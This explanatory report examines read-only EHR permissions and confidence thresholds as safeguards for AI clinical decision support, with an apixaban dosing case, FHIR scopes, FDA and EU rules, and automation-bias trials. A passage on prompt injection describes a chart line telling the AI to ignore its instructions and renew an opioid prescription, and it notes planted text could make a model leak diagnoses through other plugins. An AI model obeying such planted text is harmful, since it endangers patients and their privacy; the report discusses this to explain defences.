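# Read-only access and confidence thresholds as safeguards for AI clinical decision support

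## How AI advice reaches a patient, and where the two safeguards act

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations about diagnosis or treatment. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades, mostly pop-up warnings about drugs that should not be taken together. More recently, some have added large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions about a patient's chart in ordinary prose.

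Hospitals often rely on two safeguards when they let AI systems advise on drugs and diagnoses. Read-only access lets the software retrieve data from the patient's record but not change the record, place orders or send messages. With a confidence threshold, the software gives each recommendation a confidence score, which should indicate how likely the recommendation is to be correct. A recommendation that scores below the threshold either carries a warning or is not shown to the clinician. Each safeguard acts at a single point between the record and the patient, and an error that enters elsewhere can get past both.

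### The record, and the software that works from it

The electronic health record (EHR) is the hospital's digital version of the patient's chart, and clinicians also use it to order drugs and tests. It stores some information in structured fields, such as diagnosis codes, medication lists, laboratory values and weights, and the rest as free text. Clinicians still depend on written notes for histories, symptoms and plans that codes cannot convey, according to *Large Language Models for Clinical Narrative Processing*. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports that one patient's record can contain hundreds to thousands of notes.

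People use the term "decision support" loosely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, acknowledges this in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance cites a list that runs from computerized alerts and order sets to patient summaries and diagnostic aids. For the two safeguards, how the software arrives at its output matters more.

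The oldest systems run on if-then rules that experts write by hand. One of the FDA's examples is a warning that appears when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, to a patient whose potassium is low. The same data produce the same warning every time, and anyone with access to the rule can check it. These systems normally have no confidence score, because a rule's condition is either met or not.

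Rule-based alerts are less effective because there are so many of them. In the unreviewed preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them. It is much less clear how many of those overrides were mistakes, because the inappropriate share ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across the individual studies. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the alerts that matter.

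More forceful alerts seem to stop a much larger share of problem prescriptions. At the hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the problem prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped about 1%. These figures are not fully comparable because each type of alert covered a different mix of problems. The hospital handled most wrong doses as warnings and had downgraded doubtful indications to reminders.

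A risk-prediction model uses a statistical relation learned from past patients instead of a hand-written rule. Its output is usually the probability of one defined event. FDA's examples include software that estimates the risk of a future cardiovascular event from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, and software that estimates the risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant. Because the output is a probability, a hospital can check its calibration by comparing it with what later happened to the hospital's patients. The model predicts only the event its developers built it to predict, and it uses a fixed list of inputs.

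Clinicians can ask language models open questions and give them most of a patient's chart as input. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine built into its EHR. A clinician opens a tab, picks data sources and a time range, and types a question. The system then assembles the record, including notes, medication orders, laboratory results and data from other hospitals, and sends it to the model with the question. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page gives an upper limit of twenty million tokens, the word fragments in which these models process text. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports that an earlier tool at UC San Diego Health was limited to 8,192 tokens of input and output combined and summarized only selected types of note.

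Duke University's system, Scout, searches a single patient's record in several steps and cites a source for every claim in its answer. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, counted 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks over eleven months. Even Scout may not search the whole chart. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the option to search a patient's entire history and replaced it with a two-year window. The median cost of a full-history search had been $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a search of the last 30 days.

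Scout provides information to support decisions but does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Other designs go further. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) tested an assistant at a Brussels university hospital that draws on medical literature and the hospital's own documents as well as patient data. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic describe agents, which plan and carry out several steps toward a goal. In their example, an agent given the task "optimize anticoagulation for this patient" retrieves guidelines, assesses bleeding risk, checks for drug interactions and recommends a monitoring schedule.

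A model that summarizes more of the chart has more chances to get something wrong. Shah and colleagues estimated that 719 ChatEHR summaries contained an average of 2.33 unsupported claims each, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had one unsupported claim or none. During the pilot, reviewers found that the errors mostly concerned the order of events, numeric values such as laboratory results, who had performed an action, and the overall direction of care. An error in a numeric value can change a dose. Scout appears to do better, although the sample is small. A manual review of 187 of its claims during a randomized trial found no fabricated content.

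Both checks compare the software's output with the record. Neither can reveal that the record itself is wrong.

### A dose that depends on an old weight

An 82-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart, raising the risk of stroke. Her doctor wants to start apixaban (Eliquis), which makes blood less likely to clot. Under the US label, most patients who have atrial fibrillation without certain valve diseases take 5 mg twice daily. The dose drops to 2.5 mg twice daily for those who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear, so a high value suggests poor kidney function.

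She weighs 58 kg. The record still shows 64 kg, from an earlier visit.

| Criterion on the label | The patient today | The patient in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Age 80 or over | 82 (met) | 82 (met) |
| Weight 60 kg or less | 58 kg (met) | 64 kg (not met) |
| Creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more | 1.2 mg/dL (not met) | 1.2 mg/dL (not met) |
| Number of criteria met | 2 | 1 |
| Dose under the label | 2.5 mg twice daily | 5 mg twice daily |

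The system applies the rule correctly but recommends 5 mg, double the right dose. A better language model with only the same record would make the same mistake, and so would a simple if-then dosing rule. If the recommendation came with citations, the one for her weight would lead to a real entry of 64 kg, and a check like the one Stanford ran on its summaries would count the weight as supported.

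The FDA recommends that decision support software show clinicians relevant unknowns, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. That would help with a blank field or a weight of 640 kg. But 64 kg is an ordinary weight for an adult, so it would probably pass any such check unless the software also displayed the entry's date.

The old weight can make other advice wrong too. Suppose she also needed ketoconazole, an antifungal that raises the level of apixaban in the blood. Under the label, prescribers should halve a 5 mg dose of apixaban when combining the two drugs, but avoid the combination in a patient who already takes 2.5 mg. Software that used 64 kg would start at 5 mg, halve it, and recommend 2.5 mg with the antifungal. With the correct weight, her starting dose would be 2.5 mg, so under the label she should not take the two drugs together.

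Too much apixaban is dangerous because the drug can cause serious and sometimes fatal bleeding, as its label warns. A lower dose is not safe for everyone either, because the drug is meant to prevent strokes, and the label's most prominent warning is about the clots that can follow when patients stop taking it too early. By published estimates, adverse drug events (injuries from medicines) cause 2.4 to 3.6% of hospital admissions, and 69% of those events were preventable. Anticlotting drugs are among the main causes. Diagnostic errors cause harm in a related way, because the patient receives treatment for a disease they don't have while the real one progresses.

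### From record to order

To advise on apixaban, the software first retrieves the patient's age, weight, creatinine, diagnosis and current drugs from the EHR. The model turns these into a recommendation. If the system has a confidence threshold, the software also computes a confidence score.

The threshold acts here, between the model and the clinician. Suppose the hospital has set it at 0.90. If the recommendation of 5 mg scores 0.80, the software either flags it, showing it with a warning that it needs closer review, or withholds it, leaving the doctor to work out the dose unaided. If the recommendation scores 0.95, it appears on the screen without a warning. Dinc and Ardic include this type of check among the functions of a medical agent, which they say should identify low-reliability recommendations for a clinician to review.

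The doctor now accepts the advice, changes it or ignores it. Stanford and Duke both prepare their users for this step. Stanford stresses in its training video that users must verify the model's output before basing a decision on it, and Duke requires a course of about eleven minutes. Scout's citations also help users check the advice, because clicking one opens the source note or data point behind the claim.

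If the doctor agrees with 5 mg, they enter the order in the EHR and sign it. The pharmacy dispenses the tablets and the patient takes them. Read-only access acts between the model's recommendation and the doctor's order. The software cannot write to the record, so its recommendation cannot become a prescription unless a person enters and signs the order.

In an intermediate arrangement, software drafts an order that takes effect only when a clinician signs it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats drafting an order and placing one as different levels of agency, and argues that human oversight is most meaningful before an irreversible action, rather than as a nominal final review. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* similarly separates recommendation, authorization and execution, and keeps a licensed clinician or another designated person as the decision-maker of record.

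In the apixaban case, both safeguards can work as designed and the patient can still receive the wrong dose. Read-only access stops the software from ordering 5 mg, but the doctor then orders that dose. The threshold stops the recommendation only if its score is low, and there is no obvious reason it would be, since every input is present and the label's simple rule gives a clear answer from the record. A missing weight might have lowered the score and triggered a flag, but a wrong, plausible weight is much harder for the software to detect.

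Only the doctor is left to catch the error and, unlike the software, the doctor can see the patient. A doctor who notices that she looks thinner than 64 kg, or who weighs her, will catch it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, makes this less likely, and experiments can measure by how much.

Each safeguard would be more useful in a slightly different case. If the software could place orders by itself, it might repeat the same mistake for every patient with an outdated weight before anyone checked. Read-only access prevents this by not letting the software place orders. If the model had confused two laboratory values in a long chart, its confidence score might have been low enough for the threshold to catch the error. Evidence is needed on which harms each safeguard stops in practice and which get past both.

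## Read-only access: what it blocks and how it is enforced

Read-only access prevents changes to the record, orders and messages, but it does not affect the quality of the software's advice. A read-only system can still recommend ten times the right dose of a drug, though a person would have to enter the order.

Vendors also sell products that do more, such as filling in an order for the doctor to sign. Readers can't tell from names like "assistant" and "agent" whether a product can do this, so it helps to have a scale based on what the software is allowed to do.

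### Five levels of authority

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels for AI clinical decision support, from A0 to A4. The right-hand column illustrates each level with a patient who has a low potassium result.

| Level | Liu and Liu's name for it | A patient with low potassium |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software shows the result next to the patient's earlier values. |
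| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends a potassium supplement and a dose. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order, which takes effect once a clinician approves it. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It places the order itself if the case falls within limits the hospital set beforehand. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the patient's potassium over several days, changing doses and tests as results come in. |

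Read-only software can work only at A0 or A1. Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary, where software starts to prepare actions that a computer can carry out. Read-only software can therefore recommend a supplement in text, but it cannot prepare an order in the EHR's own format, with the drug, dose and frequency filled in, that needs only a signature.

At A2, the clinician's authorization has to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who signs twenty draft orders with one click has arguably not authorized any of them specifically, and one who can't see which laboratory value a dose depends on is not well informed.

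Two different designs fit A2, and neither is read-only because both write to the EHR. In one, the software saves a draft order in the EHR and the clinician signs it there. The software only needs permission to write drafts, and a bug might leave a wrong draft in the chart. In the other, the clinician presses "approve" in the AI application, which then submits the order. That application must have permission to place orders, and only its own code makes it wait for the click, so a bug could send an order that nobody approved.

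The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the software can act without a person authorizing each case. People still exert control at A3 by deciding in advance which kinds of cases the software may handle.

Liu and Liu assign a level to each combination of task and action within a hospital's workflow, not to a whole product, so the same assistant could be at A0 when it summarizes a chart and at A2 when it prepares a prescription. They think A1 or A2 may remain appropriate, and they don't treat higher levels as a goal for every hospital. The scale is a proposal, and they want independent researchers to assess whether different people would classify the same system the same way.

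### How a hospital blocks writing

Many AI tools connect to the EHR through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format for exchanging health data. FHIR divides a record into "resources" such as AllergyIntolerance and Observation, which covers laboratory results and vital signs. A companion standard, SMART on FHIR, sets out how an app gets permission to use these resources.

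Each permission is called a scope. HL7, the organization that maintains both standards, defines these scopes in its *SMART App Launch* specification. The scope `patient/Observation.rs` lets an app read and search a patient's observations, and `patient/Observation.cu` lets it create and update them. The remaining letter, d, stands for delete. Write access does not include read access, so an app could add observations without being able to see any.

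When a clinician opens an AI tool from a patient's chart, the tool requests scopes from the EHR's authorization server, which can grant fewer than requested. An app that requests `patient/AllergyIntolerance.cruds`, which is full access to allergies, may receive only `patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs`. The tool then receives an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to each request. When the tool requests potassium results, the server checks that the token permits reading observations and returns the results. If the tool tries to save a new observation, the server rejects the request because the token doesn't permit writing.

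Developers can easily request more access than an app needs. One of HL7's own example tables pairs the goal "Read all available data about a patient" with the scope `patient/*.cruds`, which would also let the app create, update and delete data. For a tool that only reads, `patient/*.rs` is enough. The asterisk is also a risk because it covers every resource type, including any the hospital makes available later.

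The clinician's chart permissions also limit the app, because a scope cannot give an app more access than the user has. If a nurse can't open certain psychiatric notes, an app working under the nurse's account can't retrieve them either. The server may return an error or a normal response with some records left out. An incomplete response could mislead a language model. If the missing note describes an allergic reaction, the model might report that it found no allergies.

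Some software runs with no user signed in, such as an alert engine that monitors every laboratory result in a hospital. HL7 has separate system scopes for such software. A policy the hospital configures in advance replaces the user's permissions, so a mistake in it could expose every patient's data rather than only the charts one clinician can open.

Hospitals and developers can also restrict the tools that a model may call. A language model only produces text. To get data, it writes a request to use a tool, which is a function that developers have made available, such as one that fetches laboratory results. The surrounding application runs the function. If no tool can place orders, the application cannot carry out a request to place one. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends a list of permitted tools alongside explicit permissions for actions, and Dinc and Ardic report that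 many medical agents already work within predefined areas of action.

Such a list needs careful checking because some tools can do more than their names suggest. A tool that runs code or browses the web might be able to send data elsewhere or operate another system. Software that operates the EHR by clicking on the screen, as a clinician would, isn't limited by SMART scopes, so it could do anything the signed-in clinician can do unless the hospital blocked it in some other way.

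Finally, an audit log records which data the software requested and when. It doesn't prevent anything, but it helps the hospital find out what happened. If the tool works under a clinician's account, the log should also show that software made the request. Otherwise, the clinician would appear to have read hundreds of charts that the software opened. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a checklist for security managers, recommends finding out whether a product logs what each agent did and on whose behalf.

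### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a permission

A developer can also write "never place an order" in the prompt, the text that a model receives along with the user's question. This usually works, but the instruction only influences the model's output, and nothing outside the model enforces it. The model might miss the instruction when the patient's chart is very long, or might not treat a request to "continue her usual tablets" as an order.

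Text in the record can also lead the model to disregard the instruction. Charts contain letters from other hospitals and documents that patients bring in, and someone could add a line telling the AI to ignore its earlier instructions and renew an opioid prescription. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A model that follows the added line may try to renew the prescription, but if the software has only read scopes, the server will refuse the request regardless of the text in the chart.

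Prompts are still useful for things that permissions can't express, such as asking the model to give the date of every patient weight it uses. To find out whether permissions or the prompt is blocking orders, a hospital can connect the software to a test copy of the EHR with made-up patients, remove the prompt's instruction not to place orders, and request an order. If the order goes through, the hospital was relying on the prompt.

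### Two systems that read the record

*Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, September 1, 2026) announces a connection between ChatGPT and the EHR made by Epic, a major US vendor. Clinicians can ask, for example, what has changed since a patient's last visit, and ChatGPT answers from the record and points to the supporting entries. The seven launch partners include HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and UCSF Health. UCSF is a pilot partner, and its chief executive says its staff are still exploring how the connection can help.

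The Epic plugin for ChatGPT is "currently read-only", according to OpenAI's customer help page, *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*. The plugin cannot update records, place orders, message patients or override a user's chart permissions. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* also reports, based on OpenAI's account, that it writes nothing back to the record. The word "currently" suggests that OpenAI may add other abilities later, so hospitals have reason to recheck permissions after updates.

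Before the connection works, the hospital's Epic team must enable the app and confirm which FHIR resources it may use. An administrator of the ChatGPT workspace must also choose which staff roles can use it and review the tool settings. Each clinician then signs in with their own Epic account. The administrator's settings cannot grant additional access in Epic, so a mistake in them would not by itself let the software write to the record. OpenAI also has hospitals try the connection with synthetic records before using real ones.

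OpenAI had physicians evaluate ChatGPT's responses in 27 clinical use cases, including medication review and handoff summaries. Of their 4,363 ratings, 99.1% were "safe" and about 39 were not. OpenAI's announcement doesn't break these results down by task or by how serious the problems were. The figures count ratings rather than responses, so a response that two physicians rated would count twice.

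If the same share of answers were not safe in everyday use, a hospital whose clinicians asked 1,000 questions a day would get about nine unsafe answers daily. Read-only access would not prevent any of them, because the problem is in what the clinician reads. OpenAI tells users to check the source record and the relevant dates before relying on a response. A doctor who did so in the apixaban case might have noticed that the weight was old.

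Stanford's ChatEHR also reads the record through FHIR. According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), it inherits the credentials of the clinician who opens it and the identity of the patient whose chart is open. All requests to language models pass through a single Stanford-run gateway that handles authorization, logging and monitoring. The engineers describe their connection as "read" access but do not state whether any part of the platform can write.

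An early version of ChatEHR read from a reporting database, a separate copy of the record that Stanford updated every night. Software that can reach only such a copy cannot alter the live record. However, the copy can be almost a day out of date, so it may lack a new laboratory result or still list a drug that has been stopped. The engineers abandoned it because clinicians need current data.

In the three months after ChatEHR launched to all physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025, it had 1,075 users and about 23,000 sessions. Shah Lab reports that by July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users and over 150,000 sessions. About 60% of its usage comes through programming interfaces, without a conversation. These automate repetitive tasks, such as screening 600 charts to find 10 to 40 patients eligible for inpatient hospice care. The seven automations that Shah Lab lists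 sort charts, referrals and bills so that staff know which to deal with, and none of them places an order.

### Software that prepares orders or issues them

Oracle (2026), which also sells an EHR, announced automated order creation for US customers on February 2, 2026. Its Clinical AI Agent listens to an appointment and drafts orders for lab tests, imaging and prescriptions. According to HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026), the software also uses the patient's history, previous orders, the physician's "favorites" and the organization's standards to propose doses. A draft could therefore contain a dose the doctor never said aloud.

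The physician reviews and approves these drafts (Becker's Hospital Review, *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*), so order creation is at A2. Oracle still offered the feature in August 2026, when it added tools for billing codes, dictation and chart review (Oracle, 2026).

Epic released a similar product, AI Charting, two days after Oracle's announcement. Awesome Capital's blog post *Major EHR vendors expand AI tools* (2026) describes it as listening to visits and drafting notes and suggested orders in real time. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a chapter in a more recent handbook for leaders of academic medical centers, describes Epic's "Chart with Art" as able to query clinical data on its own and fill in order sets, which are standard groups of orders for a condition.

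ChatGPT can have read-only access to an Epic record while Epic's own software drafts orders in the same record. A hospital that describes its AI as read-only may be describing only one of several connections.

Other software acts without a signature, such as the inbox tools mentioned in the same handbook chapter, which in some configurations send replies to patients. The chapter warns that failures in such systems happen faster and are harder to trace than a clinician's misreading of a recommendation, and are more likely to cause further harm before anyone notices.

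Utah's pilot of autonomous prescription renewals belongs at A3 in Liu and Liu's terms, because the software can renew a prescription without a clinician's approval. In place of the signature required at A2, the pilot has to rely on limits and on rules for escalating cases to a person. A renewal is a narrower decision than a new prescription, since a clinician has already chosen the drug and dose, but it can still be wrong if the patient's weight, kidney function or other drugs have changed since then.

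Professional guidance lets hospitals decide how strictly to limit AI systems. The American Medical Association released a nonbinding framework for AI agents on October 13, 2026. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the framework calls for healthcare providers to define what an AI system may do and what oversight it needs. It also makes clinical authority depend on evidence of performance.

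### What hospitals gain and what they give up

The main benefit of read-only access is that a clinician must act before any order is placed, which gives them a chance to notice a mistake. In experiments, however, clinicians sometimes followed wrong advice.

Read-only access also keeps the AI's errors out of the patient's record. Stanford's summaries averaged more than two unsupported claims each, and in a read-only system those claims stay in the chat window. If the software saved its summaries to the chart, other clinicians, and any AI system that later read the chart, could treat the errors as facts.

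Read-only access gives incomplete protection because clinicians can copy text. Shah and colleagues even list the use of generated text in notes as a possible measure of an automation's benefit. If a doctor pastes a wrong summary into a note, the error enters the record regardless of the software's permissions.

The most obvious drawback of read-only access is extra work. Before ChatEHR, Stanford offered its staff a separate web application called SecureGPT, and users had to copy text from the chart into it. Shah and colleagues found that this limited SecureGPT's adoption for tasks that need a lot of context, such as summarizing a patient's history. ChatEHR removed that step, but with read-only access, clinicians still have to enter its recommendations into the order screen by hand.

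Retyping can introduce errors, such as a misplaced decimal point or an order in the wrong patient's chart. A draft order avoids some of these errors, but a doctor can sign it without reading it. It isn't obvious which leads to fewer wrong orders. A hospital could find out by comparing signed orders with what the software recommended and what the patient needed.

Delay is more serious in an emergency. Suppose the software finds a dangerously high potassium result at 3 a.m. It cannot order treatment, and under a strict definition of read-only access it cannot page the doctor either, so no one sees the result until someone opens the tool. Hospitals can reduce this risk by having a separate alert system send a fixed message to the clinician on call, while the AI's connection to the record remains read-only.

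Sending a message does not in itself treat the patient, so Shah and colleagues also monitor the proportion of patients identified by an automation who then receive the recommended follow-up.

### What the software can still read and send

Read-only access does not limit how much the software reads. A patient who comes in with a sprained ankle may have an old psychiatric admission or a note about violence at home in the chart. The doctor is usually allowed to open those entries but has no reason to look for them. An AI summary can put them on the screen anyway, perhaps with a relative in the room. That harms the patient's privacy even if no data leave the hospital.

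In ChatEHR's first three months, its users' sessions involved over 19 billion tokens, according to Shah Lab, or more than 800,000 per session on average. The same text may count more than once when a user asks several questions, but no clinician reads nearly that fast during a visit.

HL7 advises developers to request only the access a task requires, a principle called least privilege. Under HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, an app that needs only vital signs should request only the observations in that category. This works well for a tool with one fixed job. A chat tool is harder to restrict because the app gets its access scopes before the clinician asks a question. The model may miss a drug interaction or an old bleed if the scopes are too narrow, but full access lets it read psychiatric notes even when the question is about an ankle.

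As a compromise, ChatEHR has a menu of data sources and time ranges that lets clinicians narrow the search for each session, but this depends on them taking the trouble to do so. OpenAI similarly asks its users to use only the patient information a task needs, but this request is not a technical limit. OpenAI's users can name a patient in their question, so the software can retrieve data from any chart that their Epic permissions and the hospital's settings allow.

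An app may also keep reading data after the clinician has left. HL7 explains that an app can request a token that lets it renew its access when the user is no longer online. Hospitals can refuse this token to tools that only need to answer questions during a visit.

Disclosure outside the hospital is a separate risk. When an outside company runs the model, the hospital has to send it parts of the record. OpenAI tells hospitals to confirm that they have a Business Associate Agreement, the contract that US health privacy law requires for such arrangements. It warns that enabling a plugin does not automatically bring every product or workflow under that contract. Stanford plans to have vendors work through its own platform so that identifiable patient data never leave the organization.

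Data can also leave through other tools in the same workspace. OpenAI offers plugins for Slack, Google Drive and other business systems alongside the Epic connection. If a hospital enabled a plugin that could post messages, the model might read a diagnosis in Epic and include it in a message to the wrong channel. Read-only access to Epic would not prevent this, because the scopes that the EHR checks do not apply to Slack. An attacker could try to cause the same kind of leak by planting an instruction in a document that the model reads.

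Even a read-only search can disclose information, because it sends a query. OpenAI's plugin for public data can search ClinicalTrials.gov for suitable studies. If a query combined a rare diagnosis with the patient's age and home town, it might identify the patient.

*Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* treats reading, writing and sending as separate classes of action, each with its own level of autonomy. A hospital could apply this to sessions in which the AI reads patient charts by removing every tool that sends data outside the hospital, or by having a person approve each outgoing message. An audit log would reveal a disclosure only after it could no longer be undone, whereas a pharmacist can still stop a wrong order before the patient takes the drug.

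## Clinician review: what the rules assume and what experiments find

Read-only access protects a patient from wrong advice only if three things are true:

1. The software cannot act, so a clinician has to.
2. The clinician checks the recommendation before acting on it.
3. The check catches the error.

A hospital can stop the software from acting by restricting its permissions, and can test those permissions with made-up patients. But no EHR setting can guarantee that clinicians will check the software's output or that their checks will catch its errors, and US and European rules rely on both.

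### When decision support is not a medical device

In the US, makers of medical devices have to meet FDA requirements, which can include a review before the product goes on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a device. Under the law, as FDA interprets it in its January 2026 guidance, a software function is exempt if it meets four criteria:

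1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

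None of the criteria concerns what the software can write to the record. FDA's examples of exempt software even include sets of orders from which a clinician can choose.

FDA recommends that developers meet Criterion 4 by stating who should use the software and for which patients, identifying the data it needs, and describing in plain language how they built and validated it. The output should also show the patient-specific information behind the recommendation. In one of FDA's examples, software reads a patient's chart and latest mammography report and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, but it fails Criterion 4 because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it considered or which variables mattered most, so FDA treats it as a device.

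Criterion 4 is about whether a clinician can review the advice. FDA says some developers may need usability testing, but it doesn't ask them to show that clinicians review the advice in practice, or find errors when they do.

Software could meet Criterion 4 in the apixaban case and still recommend the wrong dose, because a doctor could follow every step of its reasoning without finding the error in the recorded weight. Seeing the date of that weight might make the doctor doubt it, but FDA's general recommendations don't include displaying the date of each input. In one FDA example, however, software that uses the daily step counts of patients with lung disease also displays the measurement date.

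FDA wants clinicians to see the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients in whom performance varied widely, and to know about missing or unexpected inputs. From this information, a doctor might learn that a model was right for 90% of the patients in a study, but not whether the recommendation for the current patient is doubtful. FDA does not ask for a confidence score or any other estimate of how likely a particular recommendation is to be correct, though developers may add one. Software can qualify for the exemption without read-only access or a confidence threshold, as long as a clinician can review its advice.

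### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA issued the guidance on January 6 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA did not seek public comment first, which they consider unusual for more than minor changes.

Under FDA's reading of Criterion 3, exempt software offers a clinician options, such as a ranked list of treatments, while software that gives one specific output or directive is a device. FDA now says in its guidance that it does not intend to enforce device requirements for single-recommendation software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use. The National Law Review notes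 that FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

For the patient on apixaban, 5 mg would look like the only appropriate dose, because the label gives no alternative for someone who meets one criterion. Showing only that dose also gives the doctor nothing to compare it with. If the software listed both the 5 mg and 2.5 mg doses and which patients should receive each, the doctor might notice that the patient is close to the 60 kg limit.

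FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive task to meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device, as is software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. FDA could choose not to enforce its device requirements for a similar tool that predicts a patient's longer-term risk.

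Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to Criterion 4. FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. It argues that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. Its only cited source on automation bias is a 2004 conference paper about time-critical decision support systems.

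FDA's argument gives a good reason to regulate urgent software, but it doesn't show that clinicians with more time will check. More information on the screen may not help either. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that FDA now emphasizes avoiding information overload and putting the details most relevant to the decision first.

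### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

In the US, a clinician's ability to review the advice can exempt software from device rules, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organizations that use the systems, such as hospitals, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

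These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices, so it probably applies to much of the decision support in hospitals.

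Article 14 demands more than Criterion 4 because it requires designers to address automation bias. But being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily protect people from it, and trials have tested doctors who had good reason to know about automation bias.

### Do clinicians check?

Time is the easiest part of clinician review to measure. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear specialists and residents to diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums, first on their own and again three months later with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. They had up to a minute for each image, but the median time was three seconds in both sessions. Only three of the readings with AI reached the limit.

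The three-second figure shows that clinicians can have plenty of time and use little of it, although they were not necessarily careless, since three seconds may be enough for an experienced clinician. FDA's examples of exempt software describe a clinician who is "expected to have sufficient time and training", but they don't address how much of that time the clinician will spend checking.

Clinicians also defer more when they see the AI's answer before they have formed their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which this happened to physicians as well as laypeople, and in which explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when they came first. A doctor who asks a chat tool which dose a patient needs will often not have formed a view yet. Some researchers recommend that clinicians write down their own decision before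 they look at the AI's. They would then be comparing two independent answers, but the software would lose much of the convenience that led the hospital to buy it.

People are also more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a problem when language models summarize long charts. A doctor can check a potassium result in seconds, but may have to read hundreds of notes to verify that a patient has never had a serious bleed.

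### Do their checks catch the error?

Several experiments have measured what happens when researchers deliberately give clinicians wrong advice. In an influential early one, which predates the use of language models in hospitals, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, JAMA, 2023). The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points.

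Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. In principle, these could have exposed the biased model, because it relied on features unrelated to the disease. With heat maps, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over the result without them could have been due to chance. This is a problem for Criterion 4, which depends on clinicians using the basis for a recommendation to judge it. The result may not carry over to software that shows its inputs clearly, because a heat map is a poor explanation compared with a list of label criteria and laboratory values.

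Qazi and colleagues published a randomized trial in NEJM AI in 2026. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for subtle errors that a trained doctor could still identify.

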